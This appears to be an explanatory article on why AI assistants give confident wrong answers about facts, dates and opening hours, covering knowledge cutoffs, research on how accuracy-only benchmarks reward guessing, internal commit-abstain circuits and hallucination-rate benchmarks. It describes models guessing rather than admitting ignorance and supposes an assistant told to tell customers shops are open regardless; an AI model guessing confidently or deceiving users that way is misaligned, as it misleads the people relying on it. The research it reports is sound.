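# Confident errors about facts, dates and times in AI assistants

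## What an assistant needs in order to answer a simple question

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. People ask them for small facts, such as which day a deadline falls on, when a museum opens, or how old a politician is. Sometimes an assistant makes a confident error, which is a false answer given with no sign of doubt.

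Questions about dates, times and opening hours are useful for studying confident errors because they look trivial and have short answers that anyone can check. An assistant can still get them wrong for at least six different reasons, and the wording of its reply usually doesn't show which one applies.

Suppose a user in Minneapolis asks an assistant, "Is the pharmacy near me open now?" at 6:40 p.m. on Saturday, December 5, 2026. The nearest pharmacy (an invented one) stays open until 8 p.m. on weekdays but closes at 6 p.m. on Saturdays, so the right answer is no. The assistant replies, "Yes, it's open until 8 p.m.," and the user walks to a closed pharmacy.

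### What counts as a confident error

If the assistant had replied "I think it's open until 8, but I can't confirm the Saturday hours," it would have been just as wrong about the pharmacy, but the mistake would have done less harm because the user would have had a reason to phone first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the rule of thumb that an assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. By that standard, a standing notice that AI can make mistakes hardly counts as a hedge, because it also appears under correct answers and so gives the user no reason to doubt this one in particular.

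An assistant can also abstain, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. "I can't check opening hours" is unhelpful, but it makes no claim about the pharmacy and so cannot be wrong about it. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore has a price. An assistant that attached a warning to everything would avoid the bottom of the ranking and would also never reach the top. (The ranking comes from the October 2025 version; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026 that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

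A lie differs from a confident error because it requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a pharmacy chain instructs its assistant to tell every customer that the shops are open, whatever the timetable shows. When a shop is closed, the customer reads the same false "Yes" that a confident error would produce, but here someone has arranged it. Whether a language model has intentions is debatable, but for practical purposes it is enough to check what information the assistant had and what its instructions were. Fiction is neither a lie nor an error. If a user asks for made-up statistics for a satirical article, OpenAI does not count the result as lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

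An answer can also be wrong because it is out of date. If a pharmacy used to stay open until 8 on Saturdays but now closes earlier, "it's open until 8" is a confident error, even though it was once correct. Adding a date, as in "as of last summer it closed at 8 on Saturdays", makes the answer true and lets the user know that the hours may have changed. OpenAI uses the population of Paraguay as an example. It marks down a reply that gives the 2022 census figure as the current population, and approves one that gives a dated figure after a web search.

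A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces instead of answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for any untrue answer that a model gives confidently. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates made-up answers from other confident errors, such as wrong opening hours copied from an old web page.

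### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text, often part of a word or number. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token for Claude as roughly 3.5 English characters, so the 33-character pharmacy question is nine or ten tokens long. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next based on the ones so far, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Some models write out reasoning in the same way before the reply that the user sees.

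The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training sets. In the first stage of training, the model practices predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, and the training process adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The weights are closer to a vast set of tendencies about which words follow which than to a table of pharmacies that someone could open and correct. A fact that appears in thousands of documents leaves a strong tendency. The Saturday hours of one shop in Minneapolis may leave none, but the model can still finish a sentence about them fluently because opening hours generally follow a familiar pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward this kind of guessing over admitting uncertainty.

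A model also stops learning from text at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and several related models, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model. On December 5, 2026, Opus 5.5's stored knowledge is about half a year old and Haiku 4.5's is well over a year old. If the pharmacy changed its hours in September, neither model's weights reflect the change.

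Anything newer than the model's training data has to come from the context, which is all the text the model can see when it answers. Anthropic compares it to working memory. The context holds the user's question, the earlier conversation, and whatever else the surrounding software adds. Its size is limited, and according to OpenAI, ChatGPT drops some of the history in very long conversations, and the user may not realize which parts the model can still see. For example, a user may be relying on a mention of Minneapolis from two hundred messages ago that is no longer in the context.

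Much of what the software adds arrives in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or developer puts before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces a real one. It includes the model's cutoff (the end of May 2026), a slot for the current date and time, and an instruction to point out when the model's knowledge may be out of date. The model has no internal clock, so it gets the date from that slot. A system prompt does not carry over from one product to another. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to the prompts in its own apps do not apply to the Claude API, which outside developers use to access the model. A developer who builds a pharmacy assistant on the API has to supply the date separately.

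The system prompt will not contain the pharmacy's hours unless somebody put them there. Otherwise the assistant needs retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. The aim is grounding, or basing the answer on evidence in the context instead of on memory alone. The model often fetches documents through a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a search engine, a clock or a calculator. The model writes a message to the program, the program runs, its output goes into the context, and the model continues from there. When it searches the web, the model receives only the text the search program returns.

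Whether an assistant searches the web depends on settings that the user probably never sees. OpenAI's *Web search* page for developers of agents explains that search is off unless the developer includes it, and that asking for a search in the prompt does not switch it on. The developer can also limit searches to saved copies of pages. OpenAI's longer guide, also titled *Web search*, says that when search is included, the model can normally choose whether to use it, though the developer can make it compulsory. Two assistants running the same model may therefore answer the pharmacy question differently, one from a page it has just fetched and the other from memory.

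### What the pharmacy question requires

A person standing outside the shop gets most of the following for free. An assistant has to obtain each item from somewhere:

- Today's date, and from it the day of the week, because Saturday has different hours.
- The local time. "Now" means 6:40 p.m. in Minneapolis. On Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the worldwide reference that many computers keep, it is already 12:40 a.m. on Sunday.
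- The user's place and time zone. The place determines which pharmacy is "near me," and the time zone determines the UTC offset, the difference between local time and UTC. In December, Minneapolis is six hours behind.
- The current opening hours of that particular shop.
- Any public holiday. December 25, 2026 is a Friday, and a shop that closes for Christmas will be shut that evening even though its weekday timetable runs until 8.
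- A correct comparison of times: 6:40 p.m. is later than 6 p.m., so the shop is closed.

These items come from different parts of the system. Training cannot put tonight's date, the current time or the user's location into the weights, so they have to come from the context. Opening hours may be in the weights, but they go out of date there. A model can, at least in principle, work out the weekday of December 5 from the rules of the calendar. Comparing two times also takes calculation, which a small outside program can do reliably.

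When everything goes right, the context contains the date, the time, the time zone and the city. The model calls the search tool, which returns the pharmacy's current timetable. The model then finds the Saturday hours, checks for a holiday, and compares the current time, 6:40, with the closing time, 6:00. It answers that the pharmacy closed at 6.

### Six causes of the same wrong sentence

Each row below starts from the same evening in Minneapolis and ends with the answer "Yes, it's open until 8 p.m." Suppose that the pharmacy closed at 8 p.m. on Saturdays until September 2026, and that the model's knowledge cutoff is earlier.

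| Cause | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | The weights hold nothing about this shop, and the model fills in a common closing time | Look up the hours, or abstain |
| The fact has changed | The weights hold the old Saturday hours, which were correct at the cutoff | Look up the hours, or give the date of the information |
| The clock is missing | The context holds the correct timetable but no date, and the model assumes a weekday | Put the date, time and time zone into the context, or provide a clock tool |
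| The sum is wrong | The context holds the timetable and the date, but the model takes December 5 for a Friday | Let a program do the calendar work and the comparison |
| The source is outdated | Search returns a directory page that still lists the old Saturday hours | Find a current source, ideally the shop's own page, and check its date |
| The assistant guessed the user's situation | It picks a branch in St. Paul that does stay open until 8 on Saturdays | Obtain the location, ask for it, or state the assumption |

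Two of these are easy to confuse. When a fact has changed, the old hours are in the model's weights, while an outdated source puts them in the context, in a document that was correct when it was written. Retrieval fixes the first problem but can cause the second. Anthropic says more generally that retrieval works only as well as the material it brings back. A developer who responds to old knowledge by telling the model to trust whatever the search returns makes the assistant more dependent on the directory page.

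When an assistant gives the wrong day, it can also be hard to tell whether it lacked the current date or miscalculated from it. Checking the context for the date settles this. A better calculator would not have helped if the date is missing, because the model had nothing to calculate with. If the date is already there, adding it again would not fix the error.

A guess about the user is harder to spot, because every other step may have been correct. The St. Paul branch really is open until 8. The guess may also come from outside the model. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described leaving the location blank and finding that the company's server had filled in the United States. That is correct but nearly useless for a user in Minneapolis, and wrong for one in Manchester, and the model has no way to tell. A wrong guess can be easy to fix, though.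 OpenAI's view is that an assistant asked about colleges in Rochester, a name shared by cities in New York and Minnesota, should answer for the New York one and mention that the user may have meant another.

Users can fix some of these problems themselves. Typing "I'm in Minneapolis and it's 6:40 on Saturday evening" tells the assistant the time and the user's approximate location, but it doesn't correct outdated opening hours. Correcting those requires a current source, and only the developer can give the assistant a search tool.

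A correct answer does not show that the parts are working either. If the developer tests the assistant at noon on a Tuesday, when both branches are open until 8, all six faults produce the same correct reply, "Yes, it's open until 8 p.m." The invented closing time happens to be right, the old Saturday hours do not apply, and mistaking Tuesday for Monday does not change the answer.

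## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. The prompt told the model to reply with a day and month only if it knew. They asked three times and got "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai was born in the autumn, so all three dates are wrong.

The replies also disagree with one another, which suggests that the model had not learned any particular date and made one up each time. A user who asked only once couldn't tell, because "15-06" looks the same whether the model learned it or made it up. The invented 8 p.m. closing time in Minneapolis is the same kind of error.

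Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to both stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, makes it produce plausible falsehoods. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, should remove them, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and adds new experiments.

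### Why predicting text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement, such as "Kalai was born on June 15", with judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model that would do badly at judging statements must also make errors when generating them.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the pretrained model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. The proof turns this model into a true-or-false classifier that accepts a date only if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of false answers, which is 1/364 here because 364 of the dates are false. Since 1/365 is just below 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one.

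The classifier then takes a test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. It gets the false half right and the true half wrong, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. The theorem connects that rate to the errors the model makes when it generates text:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false answers) − δ

For the unknown birthday, δ is zero and the right-hand side is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks each date equally often is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

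The factor of two comes from two kinds of classification mistake. One is accepting a false date, which the classifier does only if the model produces that date with a probability above 1/364. False statements make up only half the test questions, so the same date has a weight of half of 1/364 in the test. The mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in generation as in classification.

The reasoning is less direct if the classifier rejects a true statement. Real text contains many true statements to which the model assigns a low probability. A model that matches the overall statistics of real text must produce low-probability statements about as often as real text does. Far more of the possible low-probability statements are false than true, so most of the ones the model produces will be false.

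The term δ measures how far the model departs from those overall statistics by comparing the total probability it gives to statements above the threshold with their share of real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements.

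Cleaning the training data is not enough to prevent these errors, because the theorem already assumes that every training statement is true. Adding examples of "I don't know" doesn't remove the problem either, since the proof allows for those too. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text badly and its δ would be large, because ordinary writing nearly always continues with a date after the words "she was born on".

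### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues estimate a pretrained model's minimum error rate from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which they call the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model may learn them perfectly, because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. Suppose a tiny training set contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people from local obituaries. The singleton rate, the share of statements about people who appear only once, is two in ten. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement is about someone new is also about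 two in ten. The model has no information about that new person, so any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

The exact result subtracts some corrections. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

when the questions concern birthdays. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the first two corrections take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves roughly 19% for a model whose δ is zero. With only ten thousand examples the middle correction alone is about 90 points, and the formula gives no useful information. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a learning method exists whose error rate comes out almost exactly at the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the lower limit by much. They report that later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely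 bear out the relationship.

Country capitals are at the other extreme. Each appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The opening hours of a single shop are probably somewhere between capitals and birthdays. Few documents mention them, but a guessed closing time of 8 p.m. will be right for a fair number of pharmacies. The incentive to guess is therefore stronger than with birthdays, and wrong guesses are harder to spot.

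The singleton rate does not account for every hallucination. Language models have been notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer example of a model that is poorly suited to its task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

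### How tests reward a guess

Pretraining explains why the raw text predictor guesses, but developers can use post-training to teach it to hedge or abstain before they release it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several methods reduce hallucinations, but they argue that the way developers score models slows progress.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even the birthday guess, with a 1/365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

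A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Choose a threshold t, and take away t/(1 − t) points for each error while still giving one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 version.) If the assistant's "8 p.m." has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average, and the assistant should abstain. If a directory page raises the chance to 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, and it should answer.

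A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both models know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one model guesses on those 40 and the other abstains, the first gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while the second gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Penalty per error | Threshold t | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
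|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −20 | 60 |

Something similar happened when Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because o4-mini left just 2.6% of the questions unanswered and GPT-5-mini left 63.2%. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

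Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate jumped to 76.7%. It correctly answered only about one in eleven of the questions it had previously left unanswered, so those abstentions had been well placed, even though ordinary accuracy scoring had treated them as failures.

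Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some made-up content may get 5 or 6.

They propose keeping the existing tests but printing the scoring rule next to each question, which they call an open rubric. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, comparing each model's normal answers with its answers under a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This would have caught the three Kalai birthdays. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. Its right answers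 also fell, from 49% to 42%, and the other three models' accuracy dropped too, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

When the scoring rule was stated, the models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty tested. The result at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because there the researchers replaced it with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points and the models were told this, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question. Stating the penalty made them more cautious, but they still answered far too often.

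### Calibration and confident wording

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a 70% probability to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them will be right.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its wording conveys no doubt. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But when it has to write an answer, it picks one date and states it as flatly as it would state Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues point out that including the probability would sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". The model could instead say "I don't know", or "sometime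 in autumn" if it had learned that much.

A developer can also ask the model to state a percentage confidence with each answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic benchmark, uses this method and measures how far the stated percentages are from the actual success rate. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating the result as a measure of hallucination. If every answer were marked "0% confident", a model that was always wrong would have a perfect calibration score, and one that was always right would have the worst possible score.

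Post-training affects a model's probabilities and its wording in different ways. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions with four options, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the results. The model's probabilities matched its success rate well before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers, and less well afterward. The raw text predictor therefore had the better probabilities, even though it is the version that would make up a date to complete a sentence about any stranger's birthday.

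Some loss of calibration, in the narrow sense used in the theorem, is desirable. Ordinary text almost never answers a question about a birthday with "I don't know". By saying "I don't know" whenever it should, a model avoids the errors that the theorem predicts, but it no longer imitates ordinary text faithfully, so its δ goes up. An assistant still needs to estimate how likely it is to be right so that it can decide when to abstain.

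Post-training can teach a model to hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask for more information. But if the tests that guide post-training give credit only for the right date, all of these lower the model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose testing models for what they call behavioral calibration. The tester states a threshold, such as 75%, and checks whether the model answers when it is at least that likely to be right and abstains otherwise. Repeating this at several thresholds tests the model's decisions without requiring it to write percentages in its replies.

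### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for the point at which a model settles on answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections, including many that a model could not answer from the information available. Some of these had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which the researchers had left out.

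Nguyen and colleagues measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it wrote the first token of its reply. They took the score of the most likely token that would begin a real answer, such as "Yes", and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure". The sign of the difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, correctly predicted what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

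The differences were usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models' internal states contained some information about which questions were answerable. Given one question of each kind, the measure ranked them correctly about 81% of the time on average. Still, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

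To find out which parts of a model control whether it answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which carries information from one part of the text to another, and to each of the larger blocks that process each position separately. They first tuned the gates so that the model favored answering more strongly on answerable questions and abstaining more strongly on the rest. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. Most gates moved under this pressure, and the few that didn't belonged to the components that mattered for the decision. The researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit, which made up 5.2% of all components in the median model.

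The components that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers of the model, while those that favor abstaining tend to be in late ones. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered an unanswerable question because the push toward answering had grown too large by the later layers for the push toward abstaining to cancel it.

Strengthening the two groups of components had roughly the expected effects. Moderately strengthening the abstention components, by up to three times, reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the other group reduced needless abstentions to 21.0% but raised answers to unanswerable questions to 41.8%. Each change reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, much as a general instruction to be more cautious might.

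Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the abstention components even a thousandfold left many unsupported answers. When the researchers removed the components that favor answering, the models answered more often and became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The label "favors answering" is therefore a bit misleading. These components seem to help a model recognize that a question is answerable, so removing them damages its judgment instead of making it more careful.

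Nguyen and colleagues got a better result by measuring the circuit's activity than by changing it. They trained a small separate program to decide from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The gain in correct decisions was smaller, at 6.9 points, on two sets of questions that it had not been trained on. So the models contained more usable information about whether a question was answerable than their replies reflected.

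It is unclear how far this applies to questions about birthdays and opening hours, which have answers that the model may not have learned. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and even the two larger models they added as a check have only 27 and 35 billion parameters.

Anthropic's 2025 work on how a model recognizes names is closer to the birthday case. On that account, the model's default response is that it can't answer, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses that default. This works well for Einstein, because the model has learned many facts about him. The mechanism can misfire when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. The default is still suppressed, so the model gives a plausible guess instead. Nguyen and colleagues also mention earlier findings that such misfires produce hallucinations. One would expect this to happen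 with a researcher like Kalai, whose name appears on many papers that never mention a birthday, though nobody has traced the DeepSeek answers to that cause.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that scores knowledge and guessing separately. The current version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

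Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score, which earlier versions called the index, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer. It runs from −100 to 100.

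The name "hallucination rate" invites a misreading. A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. It means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time. To get wrong answers as a share of all questions, multiply by the share that the model did not get right:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model that gets 50% of questions right and 10% wrong has a hallucination rate of 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, which is its wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right. If an upgraded version gets 80% right and 8% wrong, the rate doubles to 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, even though the model gives fewer wrong answers. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs both the hallucination rate and the percentage of all questions answered wrongly.

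Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, has the highest accuracy on the list, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap implies that it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Since it fails to give the right answer to 21% of questions, its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answers incorrectly, must be roughly 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its "Medium" setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, with Gemini 4 Argon at about the same level. Whatever its accuracy, Carbon answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so its accuracy can be at most about 66%. It must therefore abstain from, or only partly answer, at least about a third of the questions, compared with about 9%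 for Fable 5.2.

Caution doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, and its name suggests it is small enough to run on a phone.

Models from the same company can differ as well. In September 2026, on the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8%. Compared with its predecessor, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate, at 67.2% against 65.4%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6% against 63.6%. Multiplying out, wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. The extra right answers and the extra wrong ones canceled, and the two models had the same overall score. (These figures are not comparable with the newer ones, because version 1.1 dropped many easy questions and added new ones.)

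The net score subtracts one point for each error, so it favors answering whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit a quiz, but many people would want better odds that an answer is right before walking to a pharmacy on a winter evening.

### Would better grading fix the problem?

Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as mainly a problem of incentives. If the main tests stopped rewarding guesses, developers would have a reason to adopt existing methods, and models would learn to abstain. Several findings above fit this view. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered were ones it would have got wrong. The models that Nguyen and colleagues examined contained information about whether a question could be answered, but their replies did not reflect it. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% rate shows that a leading model can decline most of the questions it can't answer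 correctly.

Scoring already seems to be starting to change. Artificial Analysis gives the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate a 5% weight in its overall index of model intelligence, so developers who want to rank highly have some reason to reduce it. Accuracy on the same questions counts for twice as much.

Others have argued that hallucination is inevitable, sometimes on mathematical grounds. According to theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Their own theorem seems to support the same conclusion, since it guarantees errors in any well-calibrated text predictor.

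Kalai and colleagues reply that the guarantee applies only to the raw predictor. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of little use as an assistant, but it refutes the claim that every possible system must make things up. The practical question is how much usefulness a developer has to give up for a given reduction in errors.

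That exchange rate depends on how well a model can judge its own chances, and here the optimistic view has less support. All four models in the open-rubric test were told the penalties for errors and still answered too often when the penalties were high. Better scoring gives developers a reason to improve this judgment but doesn't improve it directly. Kalai and colleagues tested finished models with different instructions and did not compare models trained under the old and new scoring. Their claim that hallucination persists because of benchmarks therefore rests more on reasoning about incentives than on direct experiment.

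Choosing a confidence threshold is another problem. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be, and that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Even a model that perfectly follows a stated threshold has to estimate the stakes itself when someone just asks whether the pharmacy is open.

Search helps with many gaps in a model's knowledge. But when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favors guessing over answering "I couldn't find the Saturday hours".

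Better grading looks most promising for errors where the model's uncertainty is high, as with Kalai's birthday. If the probability is spread over many dates, almost any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice, and existing methods can detect the uncertainty. Better grading is much less promising when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose the pharmacy's old Saturday hours appeared on dozens of websites before the model's knowledge cutoff. The model may give "8 p.m." a probability of 95%. That clears a threshold of 75% or even 90%, so the penalty would not discourage the answer, and two separate attempts at the question will agree. The same applies when a model is mistaken about what year it is.

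## What year the model takes it to be

In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, for the key events of December 2024. According to the reply, December 2024 was still in the future. The model's documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025, so its training data ran about six months past that month. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites Willison's post among its examples of the harm that a wrong idea of the current time can do.

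A model's knowledge cutoff describes its training data but doesn't determine which year the model treats as the present in its replies. That year can be earlier than the cutoff, as it was here, and it can differ from one kind of question to another.

### What a published cutoff covers

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. According to the technology magazine Stuff, one marks the point up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and reliable, and the other, later date marks where the training data ends. The two can be the same. The page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, released on September 1, 2026, gives June 2026 for both. OpenAI gives a single date, which is April 30, 2026 for *GPT-6 Astra*. Stuff reported in mid-2026 that Google's Gemini had no strict cutoff and that its core training data reached into early 2026.

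| Model | Stated cutoff | Age on December 5, 2026 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 to 6 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | 7 months | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 10 to 11 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 15 to 16 months | Anthropic |

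Asking an assistant for its training cutoff is less reliable than looking it up. *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a May 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that GPT-5.5 gave its own cutoff as June 2024. Stuff puts that model's cutoff at December 1, 2025, almost a year and a half later. The user who wrote the post suspected that OpenAI had quietly substituted an older model. That is possible, but GPT-5.5 could also have given the answer itself. A model has no access to a record of its training data, so unless the system prompt states the cutoff, it produces a date the same way it produces any other fact it has only partly learned.

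Even an accurate cutoff marks only where the data ends. People keep writing about a month for years afterward, so the data covers the last few months before the cutoff more thinly than earlier ones. In 2024 Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues proposed a way to measure where a model's knowledge effectively stops. They took versions of the same texts from different months and looked for the month whose version had the lowest perplexity, a measure that is lower the better a model predicts a text.

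The results could be years away from the official date. RedPajama-7B, an open model whose data ran to June 2023, did best on texts from June 2019. The gap was three years for OLMo-7B but only six months for five older models.

Perplexity shows which version of a document, such as a pharmacy's list of opening hours, a model's weights reflect best. But a model could predict 2019 texts best and still treat 2023 as the present, so van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a more direct test.

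### Two tests for the current year

The first test uses grammar. The next word after "In 1960 there" is probably "was", while after "In 2040 there" it is more likely to be "will". The model's prediction must switch from one to the other at some year in between, and that year shows when the model takes the present to be.

For each year, van Adrichem and colleagues added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" and compared the total with that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the past forms have the smaller total. For example, if a model gives the past forms 60% and the other three words 35% after "In 2023 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2024 there", its associative current year is 2024. The present tense is grouped with the future because English also uses it for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The test leaves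 little out, because the five words together averaged more than 90% of the probability in every model.

The switch also appeared in other sentences, including one about a magic show and twelve that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2023" versus "The party is fun in 2023".

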